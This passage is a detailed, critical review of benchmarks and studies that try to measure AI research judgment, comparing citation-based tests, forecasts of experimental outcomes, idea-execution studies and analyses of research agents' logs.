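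Those 69 questions come closest to testing research judgment as most researchers define it. The results could mean that current models have almost none, or that nobody could have picked the better direction at that point, in which case the answer key records which attempt got lucky. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol on the test as a whole (56.2 percent at low effort and 56.0 percent at maximum), even though it reasoned longest on these 69 questions.

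### Citations

*TastyBench* scores models by how well they predict citations. It started with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models from early 2024, all with at least 20 citations. It kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to a paragraph describing the approach without the results. The tested models were shown these paragraphs in pairs and chose one from each pair. Each model's score was the correlation between the ranking implied by its choices and the citation ranking.

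Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker open models were about equally bad at this. It made no difference whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or stated that only citations mattered. Longer summaries of 300 to 400 words, available for 25 of the papers, didn't help much either. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 only when it read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results.

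The developers conclude that these models don't have superhuman research taste. They don't claim that the models are worse than people, because no people took the test. Even the weaker conclusion depends on how well a reader could predict a paper's citation rate from its idea. The developers suspect that citation rate may reflect access to computing power or the authors' prestige, neither of which appears in the summaries. If so, even a researcher with excellent taste would get a low score. With only 38 papers, it is also hard to distinguish a correlation below about 0.32 from zero.

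*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, with 300 papers from physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. A model reads a paper's title and abstract and rates it from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, instead of making a forced choice. Evaluators then compare the ratings with an index computed from databases.

The objection that citations track visibility applies even more strongly here. Citations make up 29.5 percent of the index, the prestige of the journal 15.3 percent, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1 percent, so more than half of the "taste" score depends on things other than the idea. The remaining weights also depend on reputation, because Gao and colleagues set them by how well each quality predicted citations and journal prestige in a sample of quantum physics papers.

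Without tools, the ten models scored between 16 and 30 out of 100 on a scale based on the size of their errors. The best score rose to 52 when they could look up citation counts, journals and author lists, but looking up a citation count requires no taste. With or without tools, the models' ratings barely correlated with the index on the three qualities closest to a judgment of the idea itself (conceptual innovation, novelty and disruptiveness). The models may be bad at judging these qualities, or the database formulas may be bad at measuring them.

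### The same models under different keys

Very few models have taken more than one of these tests. The five tests other than TASTE form ten pairs, seven of which share no named model. Trehan and Chopra's test shares two models with Anthropic's (Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), TastyBench shares one with Anthropic's (Sonnet 4.5), and Pan and colleagues' test shares one with Gao and colleagues' (GPT-5.6 Sol).

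Most of the overlap in models between tests involves TASTE, which shares seven models with Pan and colleagues, six with Gao and colleagues, five with Anthropic and two with Trehan and Chopra. The table compares six of the models that took TASTE and at least one of the two largest tests. A dash means the model didn't take that test. The tests use different scales, so only the order of the models is comparable.

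| Model | Baig and colleagues (expert preference) | Pan and colleagues (recorded results) | Gao and colleagues, no tools (citation-based index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60 | – | 27.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | – | 25.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 58 | 54.6 | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 55 | – | 25.5 |
| Opus 5 | 51 | 55.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 59.7 | 19.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first of 14 models when answers were scored against recorded results, but it scored below chance against expert preferences and ranked ninth of ten on the citation-based index. Grok 4.5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rank in opposite orders on TASTE and on Pan and colleagues' questions. But four models rank in the same order on TASTE and the citation-based index, except that Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 are swapped.

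This evidence is too weak to conclude that experts agree with citations and disagree with results. Two rankings of three models would be exactly opposite one time in six by chance. Each TASTE score has a margin of error of about 10 points, as large as the gap between Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluators also used different reasoning settings for some models. Even with all seven shared models, a correlation between TASTE and Pan and colleagues' test would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant.

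### Keys, decisions and noise

When two tests rank models differently, their answer keys may reward different things, the tests may involve kinds of decision that draw on different skills, or the scores may be unreliable.

Unreliable scores could account for a lot of the disagreement. Before settling on pairs, Trehan and Chopra tried a version of their test with three options and the same kind of answer key. Across the eight models that took both versions, the scores correlate 0.66. GPT-5.2 Pro ranked eighth of nine models with three options and third of eight with pairs. The order of the three options mattered a great deal. Qwen3 Max picked the authors' direction 26 percent of the time when that direction was listed first and 69 percent when it was listed last. If two versions of one test agree only this well, we shouldn't expect tests with different keys to agree much better.

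Model rankings also depend on the scoring formula. Gao and colleagues scored the same answers against the same key in two ways, one based on the size of the errors and one that also rewards putting papers in the right order. Without tools, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first of the ten models by the first formula and ninth by the second. The two rankings correlate at only 0.39.

There is also some evidence that choosing the better of two complete attempts (a parallel fork) may take a different skill from noticing that an approach is about to fail (a detour fork). Pan and colleagues score both kinds of fork against recorded results and report the scores separately. Among the 11 models that nearly always gave a readable answer, scores on the two kinds of engineering fork correlate at only 0.26, or about 0.33 after correcting for the limited number of questions. Opus 5 ranked third on parallel forks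 and eighth on detours.

However, that result depends heavily on one unusual model, Mistral Medium 3.5. Leaving it out raises the correlation from 0.26 to 0.51. The keys also differ slightly, because one compares separate attempts and the other compares an agent's first approach with its second. Scores on engineering and research questions correlate 0.68 across the same 11 models, so judgment may carry over better between these two fields than between the two kinds of fork, but 11 models are too few to be sure.

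The effect of the answer key is the hardest to isolate, because tests with different keys also use different questions. Trehan and Chopra's pilot is a partial exception, since its authors and participants chose between the same options. The majority of participants agreed with the authors on 12 of 20 pairs, excluding three ties. A model that always sided with the majority would therefore score 60 percent by the authors' key. Some of this disagreement is noise, because most pairs had only three to six usable answers.

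A better study would score one set of answers under several answer keys. Pan and colleagues already have some of the data, because their two reviewers chose a direction for each question before they saw the outcome. The paper reports only how well the reviewers agreed with the key afterwards. Comparing their first choices with the recorded results and scoring the 14 models against both would show how much a model's rank depends on whether the key is a person's judgment or the eventual result.

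## Ratings and forecasts compared with later results

Several studies compared experts' or language models' early judgments of ideas with the ideas' later results. Agreement ranged from almost none to a correlation of about 0.7. Disagreement can come from poor judgment, but even a sound judgment can differ from the later result if someone carried out the idea badly or the result is a bad measure of the idea's worth.

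### Ideas rated before and after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out research ideas that experts had already rated. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had written the other 24. All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher picked some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing its source. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Four or five reviewers from a pool of 58, who also didn't know the source of the idea, scored each paper from 1 to 10.

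| Quality | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | p-value for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.004 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the scores of AI and human ideas really changed by the same amount. It is below the usual 0.05 threshold for all four qualities, so the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is the study's firmest result.

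The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is weaker. Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four qualities. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher on all four, but no difference was significant when Si and colleagues treated each project as one data point. When they treated each of the 181 reviews as a data point, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. Reviews of the same project aren't independent, so the project-level analysis is more trustworthy.

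If ratings made before execution predict results, the ideas rated highest within each group should also score highest after execution. The effectiveness scores before and after execution correlated 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ideas. For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas was −0.32. But the groups are small, so the 95 percent intervals for effectiveness are wide, from −0.25 to 0.54 for the AI ideas and from −0.44 to 0.47 for the human ideas. Unreliable ratings could also make the observed correlation lower than the true one. If the true correlation were 0.6 and both scores had a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation would be 0.3, which is inside both intervals.

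Poor execution probably doesn't explain why the AI ideas fell further. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and identical scores for code quality. In both groups, the researchers changed about three details per project, such as the dataset or the baseline, but kept the core method. In six AI projects, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which some reviewers criticised, but the gap was just as large without those projects. However, the researchers spent an average of 19 hours longer on the human ideas.

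Si and colleagues attribute the gap to what reviewers could see. Before execution, many reviewers assumed that the method would work. One said an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements, and another called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". After execution, almost all of them discussed the results. They also noticed existing weaknesses that were hard to see in a proposal, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs.

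The later scores are also flawed. The average novelty score of the AI ideas fell by about one point, although the core methods hadn't changed. Reading a full paper may have helped reviewers recognise earlier work, but disappointing results may also have made the ideas seem less original, which would be outcome bias. Projects whose effectiveness scores fell also tended to lose novelty points (the changes had a correlation of 0.43). The fall in effectiveness scores is easier to interpret because effectiveness concerns the results themselves. It suggests that the main error was in the early ratings, when experts overrated the AI ideas.

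Good writing may contribute to this kind of error. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) took 26 ideas that researchers had revised and carried out, and compared each with an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the final texts preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and letting the judge search the literature didn't prevent this. Nobody ran those rewrites, though, so some might have worked better than the researchers' versions.

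### Choosing the idea that will win

Benchmark results avoid some of the problems with reviewers' scores. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas compared in the same conference paper, such as two methods of bypassing a model's safety training. They required at least three benchmarks per pair, counted the idea that did better on most of them as the winner, and dropped ties. A language model summarised each idea without its results, and 16 students checked the test pairs against the original papers. The error rate they found fell from 11 percent in the first round to 2.5 percent in the fourth. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

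Taking both ideas from one paper avoids comparing experiments that used different settings. But researchers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and they rarely publish a method that loses. A model could therefore score well by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this by separating the pairs in which the newer idea won from those in which it lost, and their system was about equally accurate on both.

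That system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given access to older papers, picked the winner 77 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 with the same papers but without the training scored 51.9 percent, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well.

Wen and colleagues may be too harsh in describing the untrained models as no better than random guessing. An answer had to be right in both orders, as in Trehan and Chopra's test, so chance was 25 percent rather than 50. If GPT-4.1 was consistent on 80 percent of the pairs, for example, it was right on 65 percent of those.

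The training worked only when the model learned to give the answer directly. Training it to write out its reasoning first left it at 48 percent, probably because most of the reasoning it learned from was poor. A model can therefore become good at picking winners without being able to explain its choices, which would limit its use in planning a project.

Human experts did no better than chance on 45 pairs about language processing. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 63), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4 percent, with an interval of 50 to 77). The intervals overlap, so the system's lead could be partly luck.

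Two other figures make the experts look better than they were:

- **The best expert on each topic** was right 60 percent of the time. But Wen and colleagues identified the best experts from their scores on the same pairs. With about nine pairs per topic, the luckiest of five people flipping coins would be right about 69 percent of the time.
- **Individual experts agreed with the majority** 75 percent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, however, so five people flipping coins would agree with it 69 percent of the time.

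The experts could have failed because they had poor judgment or because nobody could have predicted these results from a short summary. The system's score suggests that some of the results were predictable, but 45 pairs are too few to be sure.

Leaderboards are a second source of known results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas that had competed on the same public benchmark. GPT-5 picked the better idea 61.1 percent of the time, and a small model trained on the task reached 77.1 percent. The small model had an advantage because its training data included other ideas from many of the same leaderboards and the same years. Mule and colleagues also tested it on pairs built by Wen and colleagues and report that its skill carried over, which is some evidence that the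 skill doesn't depend on one way of deciding the winner.

### Predicting the size of a change

Newer models do considerably better when the idea is a specific change to working code. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and make changes to programs for eight past data-science competitions. One proposal was to add each taxi trip's distance from the airports to a program that predicts fares. Five models then read the code and the proposed change and predicted the new score. The table shows their results on 269 changes, with the correlations calculated from the published share of variance.

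| Model | Correlation between predicted and actual change | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.64 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.62 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.42 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.36 | 69% |

A correlation of 0.70 is useful in practice. Under a simple statistical model, an agent that ran only the change Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get about 70 percent of the gain from the best available change, compared with 36 percent if it used Kimi K3's ranking. All five models underestimated large effects.

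However, Bansal and colleagues made the task easier by asking the proposing models, in half of the cases, for changes that would worsen the score. They wanted plausible proposals rather than sabotage, but the mixture still contains more bad ideas than a normal project would, and a wider range of quality raises the correlation. The direction is also easier to guess. The changes moved the score in the intended direction roughly three quarters of the time, so a forecaster who could tell only which instruction had produced each idea would have predicted the direction about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

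Which model implemented an idea made little difference here. In a separate test, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The exceptions were mostly vague ideas, which left important choices to the implementer, or cases in which one model's program failed. So a mismatch between forecast and result usually came from the forecast itself or from random variation in training. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so they couldn't tell which.

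Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 explained 94 percent of the variance in results for classifying toxic comments but 39 percent for identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 81 percent on one task to 2 percent on another. This pattern seems to fit Sourbut's view that judgment depends on experience in a domain. But each task had only about 34 ideas, so one or two very large effects could change a model's score considerably.

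The study also allows a small comparison between proposing and judging, which Sourbut and Tong and colleagues treat as separate abilities. When the models were told to improve the score, Fable 5.1's changes did so 88 percent of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62 percent and Kimi K3's 52 percent. The three models rank in the same order on forecasting accuracy. A single ability would produce this match, but with only three models it could be chance, and it could also reflect general capability.

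An experiment in *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that such forecasts are useful in practice. A research agent was given a second model that predicted which of its candidate solutions was most promising, so that it didn't have to run them all. The agent's average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the second model could also run small pilot experiments. Both versions matched the original agent's 24-hour result in about 15 hours. The experiment changed only how the agent chose among solutions, so better choices are the most likely cause of the improvement. The additional gain from pilot experiments shows that quick tests can provide useful information that the forecasts lack.

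Research judgment also includes knowing when a forecast is unreliable, because this helps a researcher decide which experiments are worth running. *SciPredict* (2026) asked experts and language models to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The experts were right only about 20 percent of the time, and some models did slightly better. But the experts could tell which questions they were likely to get right. Their accuracy was 80 percent on questions they considered predictable and 5 percent on those they considered unpredictable. The models showed no comparable ability. If a test reported only accuracy, the two groups would appear about equal.

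### Matching ideas to later papers

Carrying out research ideas is expensive, so some researchers instead check whether others later published similar ones. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) had the language model Llama 3.3 generate 200 ideas on ten AI topics. The model could look up papers from before June 2023 for half of the ideas and received only the topic name for the other half. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025.

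A program converts each idea and each paper into a list of numbers that represents its content, and counts the two as a match if they are at least 0.96 similar on a scale where 1 is identical. Each matching paper p gets an impact score:

h(p) = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

Citations are rescaled so that the most-cited paper in the collection gets 1 and the least-cited gets 0. Venue is 1 for a paper at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. The idea's score is the highest h(p) among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

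Among the 100 ideas that drew on earlier papers, this score correlated −0.29 with novelty as rated by another language model, Qwen3-32B, −0.22 with predicted impact, and 0.25 with feasibility. Among the other 100 ideas, the correlation with novelty was −0.14, which was not statistically significant, but a sample of this size doesn't rule out the same negative relationship.

Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel, which is probably true of some models. One proposal for a general game-theoretic framework for alignment got 8 out of 10 from the judge but matched no later paper, because it was too vague to resemble any particular one. But the scoring favors conventional ideas, as any comparison with later papers does, so the scores would correlate negatively with even a perfect judge's novelty ratings. Jiang acknowledges this bias and accepts it for the sake of an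 objective measure.

The scores of ideas with matches are also rather crude. A few papers have far more citations than the rest, so after rescaling, most papers score almost zero for citations. The median score in the first group was 0.403, the score for matching one little-cited paper at a leading conference. Only the best match counts, so an idea in a crowded area has more chances to match such a paper. The measure therefore mainly reflects whether an idea is close to a popular line of work.

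Llama 3.3 may have been trained on some of the papers it was supposed to predict. Its training data ran until December 2023, six months after the start of the test period. Jiang describes this gap as a safety margin, but it would be one only if the training data had ended before the test period began. One of the paper's successes is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a method for guiding image generators with pictures, which was published in August 2023.

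The negative correlation is therefore only weak evidence that the judge's novelty ratings are wrong. The most obvious source of the disagreement is the outcome measure. Analyzing only ideas with matches, and comparing novelty with citations alone, would remove part of the built-in penalty.

### Were the unmatched proposals overlooked?

*IdeaTaste* uses later papers on a much larger scale. Six language models wrote its proposals, which covered machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research. The study measured how much the proposals' reference lists overlapped with those of 2026 papers. A language model also compared the ideas in each paper with those in the five most similar proposals, based on the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan.

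The human level is the score that the 2026 papers get when compared with one another. The agents reached about 26 percent of that level on citations and 18 percent on ideas. The human papers had some advantages, since their authors could read each other's work during 2026 and research groups often publish follow-ups to their own papers. Making the sets of proposals up to 17 times larger raised the agents' scores only slightly, so the number of proposals wasn't the main problem.

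In the blinded review of unmatched proposals, eleven reviewers rated 192 documents: 48 proposals that matched a 2026 paper, the 48 papers they matched, 48 unmatched proposals and 48 unmatched papers. Each document got two reviews. If unmatched proposals were good ideas that the field had missed, reviewers should have rated them at least as highly as the matched ones. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

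| Quality | Matched proposals | Unmatched proposals | Matched papers | Unmatched papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 39 | 38 | 50 | 49 |
| Contribution | 45 | 45 | 53 | 55 |
| Feasibility | 66 | 61 | 74 | 76 |
| Expected success | 54 | 47 | 69 | 72 |

The paper's conclusion that the unmatched proposals were weaker rests mainly on expected success, and the evidence is thin. The matched and unmatched proposals got almost the same scores for contribution and overall quality. Their expected success scores differed by about 8 points, but if individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for a difference between two groups of 96 reviews each would also be about 8 points.

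Expected success is also a forecast, because nobody carried out the proposals. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study made similar forecasts, which were far too optimistic about AI ideas and barely correlated with the later scores. The review can't rule out that some unmatched proposals would have worked very well.

The larger difference between proposals and papers is hard to interpret as well. Reviewers recognised 86 percent of the proposals as AI-generated, so most of the reviews weren't really blind. They also read the abstracts, and a finished paper's abstract often states that the method worked. Neither problem affects the comparison between matched and unmatched proposals, which reviewers recognised as AI-generated equally often.

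Human papers that no proposal had matched got about the same ratings as those with a match, so matching is a weak indicator of a document's quality. Across models, higher match rates even went with lower ratings. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had one of the lowest match rates and got the highest rating, 46.9.

Vague writing could explain part of this. In the field of machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the motivations of about a fifth of the human papers, while DeepSeek's matched 1 to 3 percent. Both models matched very few of the approaches. A broad motivation, such as reducing computing costs, fits many papers but is little evidence that the author has a good idea. *IdeaTaste* acknowledges that high matching doesn't imply high quality, and describes the score as a measure of whether agents anticipate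 a community's choices. On that reading, an agent with good judgment can still score low.

### Which measures agree

The clearest agreement is between forecasts and benchmark results, and only for some forecasters.

| Early measure | Later or independent measure | Agreement | Likeliest source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings of effectiveness (Si and colleagues) | Reviewers' ratings after execution | Correlations of 0.17 and 0.02 | Early judgment, plus unreliable ratings |
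| Experts' choices between ideas (Wen and colleagues) | Published benchmark results | 49% correct | Early judgment or unpredictable results |
| Trained model's choices (Wen and colleagues) | Published benchmark results | 77% correct | Unclear |
| Models' predictions for code changes (Bansal and colleagues) | Measured change in score | Correlations of 0.36 to 0.70 | Early judgment or random variation in training |
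| Language model's novelty ratings (Jiang) | Impact of similar later papers | Correlations of −0.29 and −0.14 | Flawed outcome measure |
| Matching later papers (*IdeaTaste*) | Experts' ratings | Little or none within proposals or papers | Matching is a poor measure of quality |

None of the disagreements is clearly due to poor execution. Only Si et al. and Bansal et al. checked for this directly, and both found that it had little effect.

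The higher agreement for code changes doesn't prove that models are better judges than experts, because the studies also differ in other ways. Making a code change involves few decisions, while a project involves a hundred hours of decisions that nobody can foresee from a proposal. Bansal and colleagues also included many ideas that the proposing model predicted would fail, while Si and colleagues studied ideas that the people who proposed them presumably believed in. The forecasters in Bansal and colleagues were models from late 2026, while the system in Wen and colleagues used a model from early 2025. Nobody has yet changed one of these conditions while holding the others fixed.

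The nearest attempt is a small test of Wen and colleagues' trained system on unpublished ideas from the same line of research as Si and colleagues' study. Researchers had already carried out the ideas, and the system had to predict whether each one had beaten an existing method. It was right on 21 of 33, or 63.6 percent, with an interval from 47 to 78 percent. A program that always predicted a win for the existing method would do equally well if about two thirds of the new ideas had failed. Experts hadn't made the same prediction, so their ratings can't be compared directly with the system's answers. A direct comparison would have been possible if experts had predicted whether each idea would beat the existing method before anyone carried it out.

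## Agents' logs compared with their final results

An agent's log records what the agent tried, what it saw and when it gave up, so unlike ratings and forecasts of ideas, it can show how the agent responds when an experiment fails. If research judgment is one ability, agents whose logs show good decisions should also tend to get better results.

### Twelve metrics from 324 runs

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, such as making a classifier fairer. All six used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same tools for editing and running code, so they differed only in how they chose what to try next. The simplest agent kept a change if it improved the score and otherwise undid it, while others kept several lines of work open at once. Each agent attempted each task three times, with 100 steps per attempt.

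A run's result is its improvement over the starting code on a hidden test. The table shows the rank correlation between each process metric and that result. Zou and colleagues also split the tasks into the nine where agents found improvements most readily and the nine where improvements were rare. Correlations in bold are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Metric | Definition | All tasks | Frequent improvements | Rare improvements |
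|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average best score | Best validation improvement so far, averaged over all steps | **0.784** | **0.830** | **0.589** |
| First improvement | Step at which the agent first beats the starting code | **−0.291** | **−0.437** | 0.017 |
| Effective dimension | How evenly changes to the code spread over many directions | **−0.140** | −0.122 | −0.065 |
| Reach | Farthest distance of any version from the starting code | **0.115** | 0.043 | 0.026 |
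| Best improvement | Step at which the best score first appears | 0.104 | −0.100 | **0.184** |
| Validation–test gap | Difference between the improvements on validation and test data | 0.097 | 0.053 | **−0.180** |
| Spread | Average distance of versions from their midpoint | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| Running time | Hours from start to finish | −0.094 | **0.171** | 0.072 |
| Valid steps | Share of steps that produce a usable result | 0.086 | **0.160** | 0.007 |
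| Late gains | Share of the improvement that comes in the second half | −0.042 | −0.018 | **0.242** |
| Uniqueness | Number of distinct groups of similar versions, divided by valid steps | 0.012 | −0.050 | 0.026 |
| Token cost | Amount of text the language model processes | −0.005 | 0.087 | −0.067 |

Across all tasks, four of the twelve metrics correlate significantly with the final result. Agents that moved further from the starting code did slightly better, but the number of distinct areas they visited made no difference.

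The correlations for reach and effective dimension are very weak. The stronger one, −0.140, accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in ranks, and neither would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing twelve metrics. Reach has almost no correlation with results within either half of the tasks. Its overall correlation probably comes partly from differences between tasks, since most agents moved further on tasks where improvements were easy to find.

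Longer runs tend to have better results within each half of the tasks but slightly worse results overall, because tasks where improvements are rare take longer. Correlations that pool runs from different tasks can therefore mislead readers about which behaviour helps.

### Why an early improvement is partly a result

The average best score has the strongest correlation with the final result, 0.784, but it already includes much of that result. The best score so far never falls, so a gain counts at every later step. If two agents gain 10 and 2 points at step 11 of a 100-step run and nothing afterwards, they average 9 and 1.8 points over the run, so ranking them by average gives the same order as ranking them by final gain.

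Zou and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but doubt that it explains such a large correlation. Differences between tasks could explain much of the rest of the correlation. The average improvement was about 0.89 on a task about making a language model forget information and 0.01 on one of the privacy tasks, so runs on the first task will rank high on both measures almost regardless of what the agent decides.

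The step at which an agent first improves overlaps less with the final result, because it leaves out the size of the gain. But it still depends on more than the agent's decisions. An agent may improve early because it chose well, because the task was easy or because it got lucky, and it then has more steps left to build on the improvement. The agent with the best average result had the latest first improvement on average. Across the six agents, the ranking by first improvement and the ranking by average result are almost uncorrelated (about 0.03), although six agents are too few to rule out a relationship.

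A fairer test would use metrics that don't depend on scores, such as reach and uniqueness, compare agents only within the same task, and run them on different language models. All six agents ran on GPT-5.4, so the differences between them come mainly from search rules that people wrote. Those differences can't show whether a model with better judgment produces a different kind of log.

### When to stop making small changes

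The best time to abandon an approach depends on the task. In a comparison of seven agents, including a new one that Zou and colleagues had designed, the simple agent that kept only improvements came first on tasks with frequent improvements, with an average result of 0.349. On the other tasks it came sixth, with an average of 0.035. Late gains were also associated with better results on those other tasks, so persistence that looks wasteful in an agent's log may be sensible for some tasks.

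The new agent starts with small changes and switches to several parallel lines of work if 50 steps bring no meaningful gain. It averaged 0.208 over all tasks, compared with 0.193 for the best of the original six. This is some evidence that a better rule for changing course improves results, but the lead is small, and Zou and colleagues tested the rule on the same 18 tasks whose results had led them to it.

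### Good ideas, weak tests and no restart

Score-based metrics don't suit research that has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on how to control the personas that language models adopt and the other on how to detect when the data in a table has changed too much for a model to handle reliably. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the language model and a separate budget for experiments. An author of the corresponding original paper then graded each of the agent's papers as a conference submission. The personas paper got 2 out of 6 and the data paper got 1, both clear rejections.

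The agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable, and both graders found them similar to their own early approaches. The agents also handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. But they tested their hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped the ones that failed. On the data question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

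An AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither restarted its project.

The agents therefore gave up too quickly on individual hypotheses and too slowly on the whole project. They would look flexible on a process metric that counted abandoned approaches and stubborn on one that counted restarts.

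This suggests, but doesn't prove, that proposing, testing and abandoning ideas are separate abilities. Even if a single ability underlies all three, an agent could succeed at proposing and fail at the others because proposing is easier. Two agents with opposite strengths would be better evidence, for example one that proposes better hypotheses and another that is better at knowing when to drop them. Testing and abandoning are also hard to separate. If an agent drops a hypothesis because it trusts a weak test, that decision is consistent with the test result, and the mistake may have been the test itself.

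Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. Like the Opus agents, this agent ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution, although it found a real dataset with the kind of change the question was about. The Opus agents left more than half of their language-model budgets unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol used all of its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. A metric based on spending would therefore score the two models very differently, even though both produced weak papers.

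The study has several possible biases, most of which Kirgis and colleagues discuss. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are coauthors of the study. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The coauthors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or became fixed on one approach. This means that experts can read the same log and reach different conclusions about which ability the agent lacked.

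The set-up may also have contributed to the failures. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. A software fault also reset the session 14 times on the data question and five times on the personas question, and each time the agent lost some of what it had learned.

### Training only the decisions

Changing only how an agent makes decisions gives stronger evidence than comparing existing agents. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, did this with an agent called MIRA. One part of MIRA reads a summary of the project and either writes instructions for the next investigation or ends the project. A second part carries out the instructions. The researchers trained only the first part, so any improvement shouldn't come from the second part getting better at coding.

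Even before training, separating the two parts seemed to help. On 30 olympiad-level proof problems, GPT-5.5 scored 67.1 percent on its own and 100 percent with MIRA. MIRA also switched between lines of argument more often. Consecutive steps belonged to the same line 77 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for GPT-5.5 alone. But the amount of work mattered more than the switching. When Samanta and colleagues made GPT-5.5 continue until it had written as much as MIRA, most of the gap in scores disappeared.

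They trained a smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, by rewarding decisions that improved a score visible during the project. They then measured success with a separate final test. The decision training covered finding equations, discovering simulated physical laws and improving small neural networks. It left out a fourth kind of task, working out which variables cause which, although the model had already learned to forecast progress on such tasks. The table compares the agents on 100 pairs of projects for each kind of task.

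| Task | Solved, untrained | Solved, trained | Pairs won by trained and untrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 50 | 63 | 58 to 32 |
| Physical laws | 8 | 10 | 65 to 26 |
| Neural networks | – | – | 55 to 45 |
| Causes | 76 | 84 | – |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the trained agent's lead on equations and physical laws, but it could explain the lead on neural networks. But when Samanta and colleagues trained a separate version on the cause-finding tasks themselves, the number solved fell from 76 to 48.

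The agent's behaviour also changed. GPT-5.5 compared 400 pairs of logs from the trained and untrained agents and labelled what the decision-making part of the agent had done.

| Behaviour appears at least once in the log | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a test that distinguishes competing ideas | 16.8% | 28.0% |
| Changes its explanation or the form of its solution | 37.0% | 46.3% |
| Checks whether an improvement holds in other conditions | 2.5% | 7.0% |
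| Makes a well-supported decision to stop or continue | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| Repeats minor variants of an unproductive idea | 33.5% | 18.8% |
| Takes a reasonable risk that improves the final result | 34.8% | 52.5% |

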